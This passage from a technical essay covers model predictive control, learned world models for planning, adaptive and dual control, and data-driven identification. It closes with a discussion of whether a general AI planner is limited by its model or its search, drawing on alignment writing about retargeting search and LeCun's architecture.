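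Each model then controls the real tank from 2 degrees, looking one step ahead and using at most 20 units of heat. After six steps, the tank is at 7.9 degrees with model A and 9.9 with model B. Model A overstates the heater's strength fivefold, so it reduces the heat too early. The tank would eventually reach 10 degrees with model A but settles at 9.9 with model B, so which model is better depends on how much speed matters. The perfect forecast score does not measure these differences in control.

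The other cause is that a planner only has to rank its plans correctly. Suppose three plans have true costs of 1, 2 and 3. If the model predicts 5, 6 and 7, each prediction is off by 4, but the planner still picks the best plan. With predictions of 1.6, 1.5 and 3, the largest error is only 0.6, but the planner picks the second-best plan.

The HIV test is an example of this mismatch. The neural network's forecasts generally stayed close to the true course of the disease, while the linear models' forecasts diverged badly for some variables. Yet control with the linear model that used past measurements treated the patient successfully, and control with the network failed.

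Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, continued training released versions of DINO-WM and LeWorldModel in 18 different configurations. At each starting point, they saved 128 candidate plans from the search, carried out every one in the simulator, and checked which plan each model would have picked. Using the same saved plans for every model separated its choice among plans from its effect on which plans the search finds.

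Forecast error fell in all 18 configurations, but on the tasks used for development, the planner's choices improved clearly in only seven. The error fell by 23 percent in both a DINO-WM for PushT and a LeWorldModel for moving a cube. On new tasks, the DINO-WM configuration closed 57 percent of the gap between the plans the planner had been choosing and the plans it would have chosen with perfect forecasts, while the LeWorldModel configuration closed 8 percent.

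To explain the difference, Lu and colleagues removed the part of the error that comes from shifting or rescaling all the costs together, which cannot change which plan looks best. Reductions in the remaining error predicted improvements in choices better (rank correlation of 0.82) than reductions in total error did (0.61). An engineer comparing two models for control would learn more from how well each ranks a fixed set of plans than from its forecast error.

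### Keeping the model and changing the planner

Keeping the model and changing the planner shows how much the search contributes. Jia and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison on the same tasks. In the table below, the model varies by column and the planner by row. The numbers are tasks solved, out of 96 on PushT and 112 on Metaworld, which is another name for the robot-arm tasks that Alrasheed and colleagues used.

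| Tasks and planner | DINO-WM | JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|
| PushT, standard search | 62 | 68 |
| PushT, four times as many samples | 70 | 70 |
| PushT, search with smoother random plans | 71 | 78 |
| PushT, search started from demonstrations | 80 | 79 |
| Metaworld, standard search | 45 | 27 |
| Metaworld, four times as many samples | 43 | 34 |
| Metaworld, search started from demonstrations | 88 | 72 |

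On PushT, changing the model under the standard search changed the number of tasks solved by 6. Changing the search, even without demonstrations, changed it by 8 or 9 with DINO-WM and by 2 to 10 with JEPA-WM. The search mattered at least as much as the choice between these two models, which counts against the strong reading. On Metaworld, the choice of model changed the number of tasks solved by 18, while quadrupling the search led to 2 fewer solved tasks with one model and 7 more with the other.

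To explain the difference, Jia and colleagues used the model to score a known working solution to each failed task. If that solution scored better than every plan the search had tried, the search was at fault. This was the case in 29 of 34 PushT failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. In every Metaworld failure, the search had tried at least one plan that scored as well as or better than the working solution. With DINO-WM, the larger search found plans with better predicted scores on 108 of the 112 Metaworld tasks but solved fewer of the tasks, which is the exploitation of model error described earlier.

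Starting the search from demonstrations helped most, by 11 to 18 tasks on PushT and more than 40 on Metaworld. But demonstrations add task knowledge that was in neither the model nor the search. They act as the environment-specific rules of thumb that johnswentworth expects efficient search to need, so a planner that relies on them is no longer fully generic.

Other experiments show that the range of actions a planner searches can matter more than its search method. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) compared four sampling planners using the same world models and the same number of model evaluations. On a two-room navigation task, the planners' average success differed by 40 points when they searched over raw actions, but by only 17 points when they searched over learned "skills", short codes that stand for sequences of actions. With skills, predictive sampling, the crude method that Howell and colleagues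 built as a baseline, was the best planner or close to it on three tasks with distant goals.

*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) tested several world models on six tasks with distracting images. When the planner searched over raw actions, every model had 3 to 8 percent success, so changing the model made almost no difference. Two of the models did better when the planner searched only actions that a trained policy might produce, and both improved on that policy acting alone.

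Alrasheed and colleagues kept V-JEPA 2.1 and changed how far ahead the planner planned. With the same amount of computing, success rose from 30 to 47 percent when the planner predicted 30 steps ahead instead of five. Giving the five-step planner nearby intermediate goals from an expert raised success to 76 percent. Those goals would not have been enough without a trained model, since the same planner with an untrained predictor succeeded 0.8 percent of the time in a related comparison.

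Lu and colleagues compared using more samples with combining several models, at equal compute. On PushT, a single LeWorldModel succeeded in 89.6 percent of closed-loop runs, and in 89.3 percent with three times as many samples. Combining the scores of three separately trained copies, which took the same compute as tripling the samples, raised success to 92.0 percent. Across nine such comparisons on several tasks, though, combining models improved success by only half a percentage point on average over a single model.

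How much a better model or a better search helps therefore depends on the starting point. When the model is untrained or badly damaged, replacing it brings nearly all of the gain. Once the model is reasonable, a better search can help as much as a better model, provided the model already scores plans the search has missed above the ones it found.

### When one change alters several parts

Most comparisons of world models isolate the model's effect less cleanly than Jia and colleagues' rounding test. In *Bilinear World Models*, Pariente, Boero and colleagues (2026) restricted their model to a form nearly linear in the state and the action so that a fast planner could use it. The planner, a Gauss–Newton method, calculates how each action would shift the end of the plan and corrects the whole plan at once. The system solved 75 to 100 percent of the tasks in four simulated environments, matching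 or beating the rival models. It planned each task in 0.7 to 3.1 seconds, while the rivals took up to 32 minutes. However, the rivals used the cross-entropy method, so the comparison changed both the model and the planner.

Pariente and colleagues also ran each of three models with three planners. The Gauss–Newton planner did well with their own model and worse with the other two. The cross-entropy method worked with all three but was much slower. No planner was best for every model, so the gain comes from the combination of model and planner. Their model was valuable partly because it allowed a quick search, as linear models did for refineries.

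Changing the encoder changes the planner's objective as well as its forecasts, because the planner measures distance to the goal in the encoder's features. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) adds a training term that raised average success from 0.3 percent to 35 percent under the same search. Without the term, the predicted cost was nearly the same for every plan, so the search had nothing to guide it. Crediting this gain to better prediction alone or to a better objective alone would be arbitrary.

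The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that treating the model and planner as one thing hides whether a failure came from wrong dynamics, a wrong objective or poor search. Lu and colleagues partly separated these causes by carrying out each saved plan and computing the objective from what really happened. If the objective then picked a good plan, the forecasts had been at fault. Before the extra training, bad forecasts explained the planner's choice in 28 to 94 percent of starting states, depending on the model and task, and a bad objective explained it in 0 to 20 percent.

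Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, blames the objective instead, after tests in a two-room environment that Lu and colleagues also used. The two findings are probably compatible, because Lu and colleagues set goals within the planner's horizon, while Jia and colleagues say Singh's result concerns distant goals. Alrasheed and colleagues also found that, with a perfect model, the distance-based objective worked when the target was near and often failed when it was far away.

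## Controllers that learn their own plant while running

In the methods described so far, engineers build the plant model before the controller starts work, either by testing the plant or by training a network on recorded data. This is expensive, and the model becomes less accurate as the plant changes, so it would help if the controller could identify the plant while running it. Engineers have been building such controllers, called adaptive controllers, since the 1950s.

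### Steering and probing

In 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described the basic difficulty, which is that every input both moves the plant and produces data about how the plant responds. He called the problem of choosing inputs with both effects in mind dual control. In the lecture slides *Adaptive Control*, Åström (2020) writes that "control should be probing as well as directing".

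Suppose a controller has to keep the level in a storage tank on target:

y(k+1) = y(k) + b·u(k) + e

Here y is the distance from the target in centimeters, u is the pump setting, and e is a random disturbance between −1 and 1. The pump's strength b is either 1 or 3, and the controller considers both equally likely. The level is on target now, but it has to rise by 12 centimeters in the next step. The table gives the expected squared error of three plans, excluding the small amount that e adds to all of them.

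| Plan | Error now | Error in the next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then act as if b were 2 | 0 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| Wait, then use a smaller input because b is uncertain | 0 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Apply an input of 1 now | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An input of 1 raises the level by 0 to 2 centimeters if b is 1, and by 2 to 4 if b is 3. The controller can therefore identify b from one measurement and then make the large move accurately. Ordinary MPC would choose the first plan however long its horizon was. It plans as if its model will stay the same, so its forecasts include no benefit from learning.

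Åström's slides treat the same problem when b could be any number. The controller keeps an estimate b̂ and a variance P, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Looking one step ahead, the best input is

u = −b̂·y / (b̂² + P)

Engineers call this cautious control, because the input shrinks as the uncertainty grows. If σ² is the variance of the disturbance, the uncertainty after the step is

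P(new) = σ²·P / (σ² + u²·P)

A controller that holds the level perfectly learns nothing about its pump, because when the level is on target, y is zero, so u is zero and P stays the same.

Caution makes this worse if the pump wears and b drifts, because P then grows over time. With b̂ = 0.5, the controller responds to a 1-centimeter error with an input of 1 when P is 0.25, 0.4 when P is 1, and 0.12 when P is 4. Smaller inputs give less information about b, so P grows further. The controller nearly stops acting until the level has moved far enough to produce a large input again.

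### Why the best balance is rarely computable

An ideal dual controller would account for the future benefit of a smaller P. It would have to plan over its future estimate and uncertainty as well as the level, so its calculation involves y, b̂ and P together. Åström and Helmersson found that two rescaled numbers could replace these three for this tank, and they solved the problem on a 128 by 128 grid.

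The calculation grows quickly with the number of unknowns. A model with 10 unknown coefficients has 10 estimates and 55 variances and covariances, and a grid with 128 points for each of those 65 numbers is far too large for any computer. The crude unit described earlier had up to 792 responses. Even with one unknown coefficient per response, the controller would need 314,820 estimates, variances and covariances. Santamaría and Ram (1997) call the exact solution intractable except in a few special cases.

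Researchers are still working out the theory of those cases. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, studied a plant with no memory, whose output depends only on the present input. They proved that standard algorithms converge to the best policy for a simplified version, where the unpredicted part of each measurement takes discrete values instead of following a bell curve. They leave open how close the simplified problem's solution is to the original's.

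Practical designs therefore approximate. According to Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, many of them start from a cautious controller and add some form of probing, for example through an extra term in the objective. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) describes a controller that looks for a plant's best operating point without knowing where it is. Its objective is the expected squared distance between the output and that point, which splits into two parts:

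- the squared distance from the controller's best guess of the point
- the variance of that guess

The controller predicts how each input would change both the plant's output and its own estimate of how the plant behaves, so it may choose an input that improves the estimate even if that input moves the output away from the target. The designer doesn't have to add a separate reward for exploring.

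### A controller that confirms its own mistake

The simplest adaptive controller fits a model to all its data, chooses its next action as if the model were exact, and repeats. Bartos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards*, warn that such a controller can get stuck with estimates that never improve.

The heated tank shows how. Its true coefficients are 0.9 and 0.1, and y and u are now deviations from normal temperature and normal heat. The controller looks one step ahead and minimizes the squared temperature plus 0.1·u². Suppose its current estimates are 1.05 and 0.2, both wrong. The best input for that model is u = −1.5·y, and the two versions of the next temperature are

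forecast: 1.05·y − 0.2·1.5·y = 0.75·y

real tank: 0.9·y − 0.1·1.5·y = 0.75·y

Every forecast is correct apart from random disturbances. As with the earlier tank under feedback, the data do not determine the two coefficients separately, so they give no basis for changing the controller's estimates.

At first the mistake raises the objective by only 7 percent compared with the correct model. But suppose the occupants now want the tank 4 degrees warmer than normal. Keeping the real tank at that temperature takes 4 more units of heat than normal, while the model predicts it takes 1 unit less.

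The objective affects whether this can happen. Without the penalty on heat, the controller would always choose the input it predicted would bring the tank exactly back to normal. If its estimates led to the wrong input, the tank would not return exactly to normal, and the error would correct the estimates. The self-tuning regulator, which Åström and Wittenmark published in 1973, has an objective of this kind. Åström calls it surprising that the regulator can converge to the best controller even when its model of the disturbances is wrong.

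The usual remedy for a stuck controller is to add random noise to its inputs. Bartos and colleagues object that noise disturbs the plant in every direction, including those already explored in ordinary operation. Their controller instead reduces the penalties on the plant's state and inputs in directions where past data are sparse, so that it explores those directions more. The calculation usually remains standard.

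For linear plants with quadratic objectives, Bartos and colleagues cite proofs that a learning controller's total performance loss, relative to one that knew the plant from the start, grows at least as fast as the square root of the running time. Their method achieves that rate, so running four times as long doubles the total loss and halves the average loss over time. Their guarantee requires an initial model good enough to give a stable controller, so someone has to identify the plant roughly beforehand. They tested the method only in simulation, on an aircraft's pitch angle and a drone.

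Nguyen, Islam and colleagues (2020) simulated MPC without deliberate probing in *Output-Feedback Model Predictive Control with Online Identification*. At every step, the software refitted a linear model and used it to solve a quadratic program. When control was poor, the inputs varied more, and the better data improved the model. The controller thus learned mostly when it was performing badly, which may be tolerable in a simulation but is a drawback on a production plant. Nguyen and colleagues offer no guarantees of stability or performance.

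### The record since the 1950s

In 1958 Rudolf Kalman designed a self-optimizing regulator that estimated the plant's coefficients at every sampling instant and then computed the input. He had a special computer built for it, but according to Åström the regulator never worked. Aircraft engineers of that period simulated their ideas and flew them without analyzing stability. In November 1967 an X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive autopilot crashed. Åström attributes the crash to gain-changing logic that did not raise the autopilot's gain fast enough.

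Around 1980, several researchers proved that some adaptive controllers are stable. The proof that Åström gives for the self-tuning regulator assumes a good deal of knowledge about the plant:

- how long an input takes to have any effect
- an upper limit on how many past values the model needs
- whether more input raises or lowers the output
- that the plant does not first move the wrong way, as the boiler in the earlier example does

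Self-tuning regulators had some successes. In 1973, researchers in Lund controlled an ore crusher in Kiruna, 1,400 kilometers away, over a home-made modem. The crusher's power rose from 170 to 200 kilowatts, and its production rose by 15 percent. A self-tuning ship's autopilot used 3 percent less fuel. The Swedish company ASEA began selling a self-tuning system in 1981, and by 1984 that business had 30 people and a turnover of 50 million kronor. These figures come from people close to the projects. Åström also reports that ASEA's specialists handled a wide range of applications, but that the company had difficulty passing the technology to its ordinary sales and commissioning staff.

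Adaptive control has had little success in commercial MPC. In their 1999 survey, Qin and Badgwell found only two adaptive MPC products on the market, Connoisseur and STAR, despite a strong commercial incentive. They blamed "the difficulty of doing adaptive control in the real world" and expected little change without a theoretical breakthrough. In a later industry survey by the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2019), about two-thirds of respondents said that MPC and system identification had had a high impact, but only about a fourth said so of adaptive control.

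Bitmead (2025) finds few adaptive control systems in operation outside telecommunications. Mobile networks are the exception because they provide excitation continually. Every data packet includes a sequence that carries no message and only lets the receiver measure the channel's behavior. The sequence uses a good deal of the network's capacity, but the system stops working without it.

Few factories would accept disturbing the product for as long as the plant runs. Without those disturbances, the estimates wander with the noise, and sooner or later the controller may badly underestimate the plant's gain, the error that made the heated tank's temperature swing ever more widely. The swings produce informative data, so the estimate recovers, but only after the plant has been through an upset.

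Qin and Badgwell call adaptive and on-demand tuning very successful in PID controllers, the simple feedback devices that regulate single valves and temperatures. In on-demand tuning, an operator presses a button, and the device briefly switches the process input back and forth so that the output oscillates. It computes its settings from the size and speed of the oscillation, and stops testing once it has the few numbers it needs. Åström describes the product as robust and in use in large numbers. The contrast with ASEA's system suggests that customers much preferred a short test that anyone could run to continuous learning that needed a specialist.

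### Automating the plant test

MPC vendors have moved in the same direction by automating identification, though they keep it as a separate event. Zhu's *Progress in MPC Identification* describes a test on a vacuum distillation unit at a European refinery. The unit's MPC controller had 8 inputs and 25 outputs, and the original step test had lasted about 12 days around the clock.

For the new test, the engineers left the old controller running and used computer-generated signals to move its six main inputs at the same time. After 20 hours, the software fitted a first set of models, and the engineers adjusted some step sizes. After 48 hours, the software graded all the expected models as good, and the engineers stopped the test at 52 hours. If the original test covered all eight inputs, the time per input fell from 36 hours to about 9. Zhu, who sells the software, claims a general saving of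 70 percent.

The new model mostly had larger gains than the old one and included two responses that the old one lacked. The old controller had sometimes overreacted, as one would expect if its model underestimated the plant's gains. The new controller was tuned to act slightly faster and was steadier, though Zhu gives no figures for the improvement.

The software relied on an existing controller, whose model somebody had built by hand, to keep the unit steady. When the software gives a response a poor grade, an engineer has to use knowledge of the process to decide whether the response is really zero or needs more testing.

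### Learning only the missing part

Some plants come with most of their model already known. Zhou and Tzoumas (2025), in *Simultaneous System Identification and Model Predictive Control with No Dynamic Regret*, write the plant as

x(t+1) = f(x) + g(x)·u + h(x, u)

The controller starts with f and g, which for a drone describe how its mass and propellers respond to commands. It learns h, which covers everything the engineers left out, such as drag, wind and the cushion of air near the ground. It approximates h as a weighted sum of randomly chosen wave-shaped functions. After each step it compares the forecast with the measurement, adjusts the weights slightly, and plans again with the updated model.

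Zhou and Tzoumas compare the controller's total cost with that of an ideal controller that knows h in advance. They prove that the difference grows no faster than T^(3/4), where T is the number of steps. The average extra cost per step therefore shrinks toward zero, but at the guaranteed rate, halving it takes 16 times as many steps.

The proof needs no assumption about excitation. It measures the cost of control, not the accuracy of h, so an error in a region the drone never visits does no harm. It does assume that h is fairly smooth and that the planner's cost stays bounded under every version of h the software might consider.

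On a real quadrotor flying a circle 1 meter across at up to 0.8 meters per second, the method followed the path better than both MPC with a fixed model and an existing adaptive form of MPC. This held near the ground, in wind, and in both together. The result is good evidence that a controller can extend a model that already has the right structure, but weak evidence about a refinery unit, where obtaining f and g took 12 days.

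### Planning from recordings

Data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) stores recordings of the plant and forecasts its behavior by adding together pieces of those recordings, instead of using a fitted model.

Suppose the recordings of the heated tank contain two pieces. In one, the tank was at 2.0 degrees, received 20 units of heat, and went to 3.8. In the other, it was at 3.8, received none, and went to 3.42. The tank is now at 4.8 degrees, and the controller wants to know what 10 units of heat would do. Half of the first piece plus the whole of the second has the right starting temperature and the right heat:

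temperature: 0.5 × 2.0 + 3.8 = 4.8

heat: 0.5 × 20 + 0 = 10

next temperature: 0.5 × 3.8 + 3.42 = 5.32

The true equation also gives 5.32, although the calculation never used 0.9 or 0.1. The method works because the tank is linear, so a sum of possible histories is also a possible history. To plan, the optimizer searches over the multipliers (here 0.5 and 1) instead of using a model's predictions, and the problem is still a quadratic program.

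A result known as Willems' fundamental lemma states when the recordings contain enough to build every possible history of a given length. It has four conditions:

- The plant is linear and does not change.
- The inputs can reach every part of the plant's internal state.
- The recordings contain no noise and no unmeasured disturbances.
- The recorded input is persistently exciting of order L + n, where L is the length of the histories and n is the number of internal variables.

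The last condition means that the input varied in enough independent ways. A constant input has order 1, a sine wave has order 2, and a signal that switches at random can reach any order if it runs long enough. With m inputs, the recording needs at least (m + 1)(L + n) − 1 samples. For a refinery unit with 18 inputs, 40 internal variables and two-hour histories sampled once a minute, the minimum is 3,039 samples, or about 51 hours of testing, even without noise.

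Noise blurs the forecasts and can also let the optimizer exploit random errors in the data. Suppose a tank stays at 10 degrees with 10 units of heat, but small disturbances make two recorded pieces end at 10.1 and 9.9 degrees. Multiplying the first piece by 50.5 and subtracting 49.5 times the second gives a combination that still starts at 10 degrees with 10 units of heat but ends at 20 degrees. The optimizer could therefore plan to heat the tank by 10 degrees without changing the heat input. The usual fix is to penalize large multipliers. The best combination is then half of each piece, which gives the sensible forecast of 10 degrees, but an engineer has to choose the size of the penalty.

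DeePC therefore removes the equation but requires most of the same plant knowledge. Engineers still choose the inputs and outputs, set an upper limit on n, judge whether the plant is close enough to linear, and disturb it to get useful recordings. When the lemma's conditions hold, the recordings determine the same forecasts as an exact fitted model would, so they are a model in another form. Bitmead similarly points out that published successes with data-driven control involved deliberately disruptive experiments on plants that engineers already understood well.

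Recordings also go out of date. At the sugar mill described earlier, the engineers discarded whole sets of older data each time a faster controller went into service, because the mill behaved differently at the speeds where the new controller acted. A controller that plans from recordings would need a person or a rule to decide which recordings still apply.

### Borrowing knowledge from similar plants

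Another approach, called in-context identification, is to train a neural network on thousands of simulated plants so that it can predict a new plant's behavior from a short recording, without further training.

A family of tanks shows why a short recording can be enough. Suppose every tank in the training set obeys

y(k+1) = a·y(k) + (1 − a)·u(k)

The tanks differ only in a, so one observation is enough to identify a tank. If a tank at 2 degrees receives 20 units of heat and warms to 3.8 degrees, then a must be 0.9. An engineer who did not know the family of tanks would need at least two observations, and in practice many more because of noise.

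The saving depends on the new tank belonging to the family. If its heater is 50 percent stronger, with coefficients 0.9 and 0.15, the same test ends at 4.8 degrees, and the best match in the family is a = 0.84. The forecast for a steady 10 units of heat is then 10 degrees, but the real tank reaches 15. A single observation can't reveal this error. Knowing the family also doesn't help with the undisturbed tank from earlier, because its data fit every value of a.

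In-context identification thus moves the modeling work to whoever chooses the family of simulated plants. This works well for products that resemble one another, such as houses or small quadrupeds, but less well for refinery units, each of which is different.

### Scarce experts and slow plants

Much of the difficulty seems to have been a shortage of skilled people. Bitmead quotes Alf Isaksson of the engineering company ABB, who says that the commissioning engineers' final hotel bill is a core measure of a control system's success. He also quotes Åström, who, when asked why good practice was hard to find in writing, answered, "system identification is like carpentry; it cannot be learnt from a book". Qin and Badgwell report that engineers had no tool for determining when they had enough data, so they generally tested plants for longer than necessary.

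Software can do this kind of work, as Zhu's did when it graded the models during the test. A language-model agent could do more of it, because much of an identification engineer's work is reading records, writing code and comparing results. At the sugar mill, that work included choosing the size of the test signals, throwing out bad data, and noticing that the first controller's behavior did not match its design. An agent might also have questioned the old pairing of flap and torque sooner than people who had worked with it for years. It would still have needed permission to run the mill without feedback for eight minutes, and the staff would still have had to accept the result.

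More skill would not have let the engineers collect the data they needed any faster. Changes in the cane upset the mill for 5 to 15 minutes at a time, and the engineers needed more than twelve hours of data to see the full range of these disturbances. They also had to run their experiments while the mill was crushing cane, which it does only from June to December.

The limit is easy to calculate for the heated tank. Suppose an engineer knows the 0.9 and wants to estimate the heater's coefficient of 0.1 to within 5 percent, and random disturbances move the tank's temperature by about 0.3 degrees at each step. If the plant's owner allows changes of 10 units of heat, the test takes 36 steps, or 36 minutes at one step a minute. If the owner allows changes of only 1 unit, it takes 3,600 steps, or 60 hours. No expert or program can shorten either test without information from somewhere else.

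Better methods cut the vacuum unit's test from about 12 days to just over two, which suggests that most of the original time came from how engineers tested it. The remaining two days are due more to the unit itself, which responds slowly and has to keep making saleable products. For such plants, cheaper expertise would probably remove most of the cost of a model but leave a wait of hours or days. For a drone or a small robot, which responds in a fraction of a second and can safely be shaken, the wait almost disappears and nearly all of the difficulty is the skill required.

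## What follows for artificial planners in general

Each controller described so far ran one plant or one family of plants, and somebody decided beforehand what its model would cover. The claim that a planner's model limits what it can do also concerns systems that pursue many goals in environments nobody has mapped for them. People who write about such systems disagree about what limits them. Some think it is the model, others think the ability to search could appear suddenly, and others think the world is too unpredictable for either the model or search to matter much over long periods.

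### Why a capable agent must contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether an agent could become broadly competent without learning how its environment works. They proved that under certain conditions it could not. Their environment has a finite number of states, and taking an action in one state leads to another state with a fixed probability P. A world model is any estimate of these probabilities with a bounded error. The agent sees the state exactly and receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. On every goal up to that depth, the agent's success rate must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible rate. Anyone who can query the agent with different goals can then work out each probability to within

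√( 2·P·(1 − P) / ((n − 1)·(1 − δ)) )

The proof relies on offering the agent bets. Suppose a burner lights with some fixed probability each time the agent tries it. An engineer asks the agent either to press the left button and then get at most k successes in ten attempts, or to press the right button and then get more than k. If the burner lights 70 percent of the time, the chance of more than 6 successes is 65 percent and the chance of more than 7 is 38 percent. The best agent therefore presses the right button for every k up to 6 and the left button from 7 on. The engineer divides 7, the k at which the agent switches, by 10 and gets 0.7 without observing the burner. An agent that falls up to 40 percent short of the best success rate could press the wrong button at k = 7, but at no other k, so the estimate would be 0.7 or 0.8.

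The table gives the theorem's bound on the error, in percentage points.

| Goal depth | Event with even odds, agent 10% short of the best | Event with even odds, agent 90% short | Event with a 1% chance, agent 10% short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 | 71 | 4.7 |
| 101 | 7.5 | 22 | 1.5 |
| 1,001 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 0.5 |

Long goals require accuracy even from an agent that usually fails, except about rare events. At a depth of 101, the agent could treat an event with a 1 percent chance as impossible and still meet the condition. If that event is an accident, the agent's competence elsewhere is no evidence that it has learned to expect it.

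The theorem also requires goals that extend over several steps. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results can be consistent with any value of P, so nobody can extract a model from them.

The experiments used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every trained agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The models extracted from the agents were still fairly accurate, and their average error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the goal depth that the agent could handle. Because the environment was so small, the results are little evidence of how easy extraction would be for a large system.

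The later paper *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes the conditions to cover agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half. Some such limit is necessary because an agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would win half its bets whatever the burner did. It would never fall more than 50 percent short of the best, yet it would know nothing about the burner.

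Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of tests. He also shows that when the agent cannot see the whole state, different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so good performance no longer reveals the true probabilities. The agent's memory must still separate any two histories that the tests separate clearly enough.

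### What the theorem implies about limits

Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where nobody can learn such a model beforehand, they expect agents to need to do some of their learning while operating, at a speed set by how fast the agents can interact with the environment. Plant tests have the same limit, as the heated tank's 36-minute and 60-hour tests showed.

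This supports the weak reading of the argument about planners, that a planner cannot plan well over what it does not model. It also explains why a planner with a bad model can sometimes perform well. The adaptive controller with the wrong tank coefficients did almost as well as a correct one until the occupants asked for a different temperature. A single goal reveals little about a planner's model. In the 20-state environment, a fixed rule for one goal chooses one of five actions in each state, which takes about 46 bits to specify, while an environment of that size can have 1,900 independent probabilities.

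The theorem shows that a model is necessary for broad competence, not that it is sufficient, so it doesn't support the strong reading that a better planner adds little. Richens and colleagues write that an accurate model can yield good policies for any well-defined objective without further interaction. That is true in principle, but finding the fastest path for a racing drone took hours even though engineers knew its equations.

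The theorem also assumes that the probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Heaters foul, so the first assumption fails on most plants over a few years. The second rules out irreversible failures, such as a melted server, which are the events people most want a planner to foresee. The bets work because the agent can try the same transition many times, which it can't do when the transition destroys the equipment.

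AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent, is a theoretical general planner without these restrictions. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on the risks of artificial general intelligence, describes such algorithms as solving AI only "in some theoretical sense", because they would need computers bigger than the universe. According to the essay, people manage with far less computation by using abstractions, such as thinking of a mass of traders as a market or a long series of chess moves as a strategy.

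AIXI lacks computing power, so it doesn't prove that planning is easy and good models are scarce. Abstraction helps by making the search feasible, and engineers do the same when they model a walking robot as a single block. What a planner can do therefore depends on having a model that is both accurate enough and simple enough to search, which doesn't establish whether the model or the search is the limit.

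### Search as an ability of its own

johnswentworth expects trained AI systems to develop a general-purpose search procedure. His main reason is that search is useful inside itself. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner looks for routes to Sacramento or San Francisco on the way, and the same procedure can solve these smaller problems if it accepts any start and destination. Training tends to favor compact solutions, he argues, and one reusable procedure is more compact than many specialized ones. He draws two practical conclusions. A system that has already learned many rules of thumb could improve rapidly once it acquires general search. And safety researchers might be able to find the search procedure inside a trained system and give it a different goal, which he calls retargeting the search.

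MPC shows that one search procedure can serve many goals and many plants, but it is weak evidence for the first conclusion. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the essay, pointed out that its definition of general-purpose search seems to include inverting a matrix to solve a least-squares problem. The formula for MPC without limits, U = −½H⁻¹g, is a calculation of this kind. It gives the best plan for any target and any linear plant, but it can't handle nonlinear plants. How much a search procedure adds depends on the range of problems it can handle, and MPC's range was wide in 1999 because engineers had supplied linear models.

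It is also unclear whether trained networks contain a separate optimizer. According to *Searching for Search*, a post on the same question, nobody understands well which algorithms neural networks learn, and there is not even a settled idea of what counts as search. MPC cannot help answer this question, because engineers wrote its optimizer as a separate program.

Retargeting is easy to try on MPC. Take the plant described earlier that first moves the wrong way, y(k+1) = 2·u(k−1) − u(k). Its controller looked one step ahead and used a terminal cost of 4·(u − 1)² to reach a target of 1. Suppose somebody raises the target to 2 but leaves the terminal cost alone. The controller now minimizes

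V = (2·u(k−1) − u(k) − 2)² + 4·(u(k) − 1)²

and its output settles at 0.67, which is lower than before. Changing the terminal cost to 4·(u − 2)² brings the output to 2. The factor of 4 comes from the plant and stays the same, in line with johnswentworth's view that heuristics depend on the environment more than on the goal. But the old goal was also written into the terminal cost. Retargeting a trained system would therefore work only if its heuristics take the goal as an input, or if somebody finds and changes every place where training has built the old goal in.

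Leon Lang, another commenter, suspects that generating new heuristics by dropping constraints also requires a system to already have a natural way of dividing up the problem. A maze planner can ignore the walls because its model represents walls separately from distances, so the knowledge of how to divide the problem is part of the model.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* goes further and treats general intelligence as a threshold, like Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computing system run any program. A system either has that property or lacks it, and one that just misses it is far less capable. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to build new abstractions for any environment and use them to pursue a goal, and a system that acquires it will become much more capable, perhaps within a single training run.

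A commenter on the essay replied that the threshold for Turing-completeness is so low that extremely simple systems cross it. If intelligence is similar, AI may have crossed its threshold long ago without a jump. The commenter also noted that playing strategic games and understanding language once seemed to need a general core, but both turned out to be possible without one.

The essay's case that language models fell short of the threshold relied partly on their lack of scientific breakthroughs. That evidence is out of date because AI systems now produce important new results in mathematics. Either these systems have crossed the threshold, or such work does not require crossing it. The second possibility would undermine the essay's claim that AI below the threshold is useless for intellectual progress. MPC's history does little to settle which is true, because MPC spread from refineries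 to quadrotors as solvers and computers gradually improved, and no one expected those solvers to invent abstractions.

### A dangerous planner made of ordinary parts

Yann LeCun has proposed a design for intelligent machines that closely resembles MPC. A world model predicts the results of candidate actions, a cost module scores the predictions, and the agent acts on the best plan. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, LeCun suggests building the costs from a few hard-coded drives whose relative weights the system can adjust, because this would make the agent easier to control and predict. He also mentions cost terms that act as safety guardrails but does not specify them.

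According to the same post, people could inspect the agent much more easily because the planning is explicit and the world model only predicts, provided they can make sense of the model's internal states. A refinery engineer can do this because each number in the model describes how one named valve affects one named temperature, but the 26 numbers inside the pasteurizer's deep Koopman model already have no such names.

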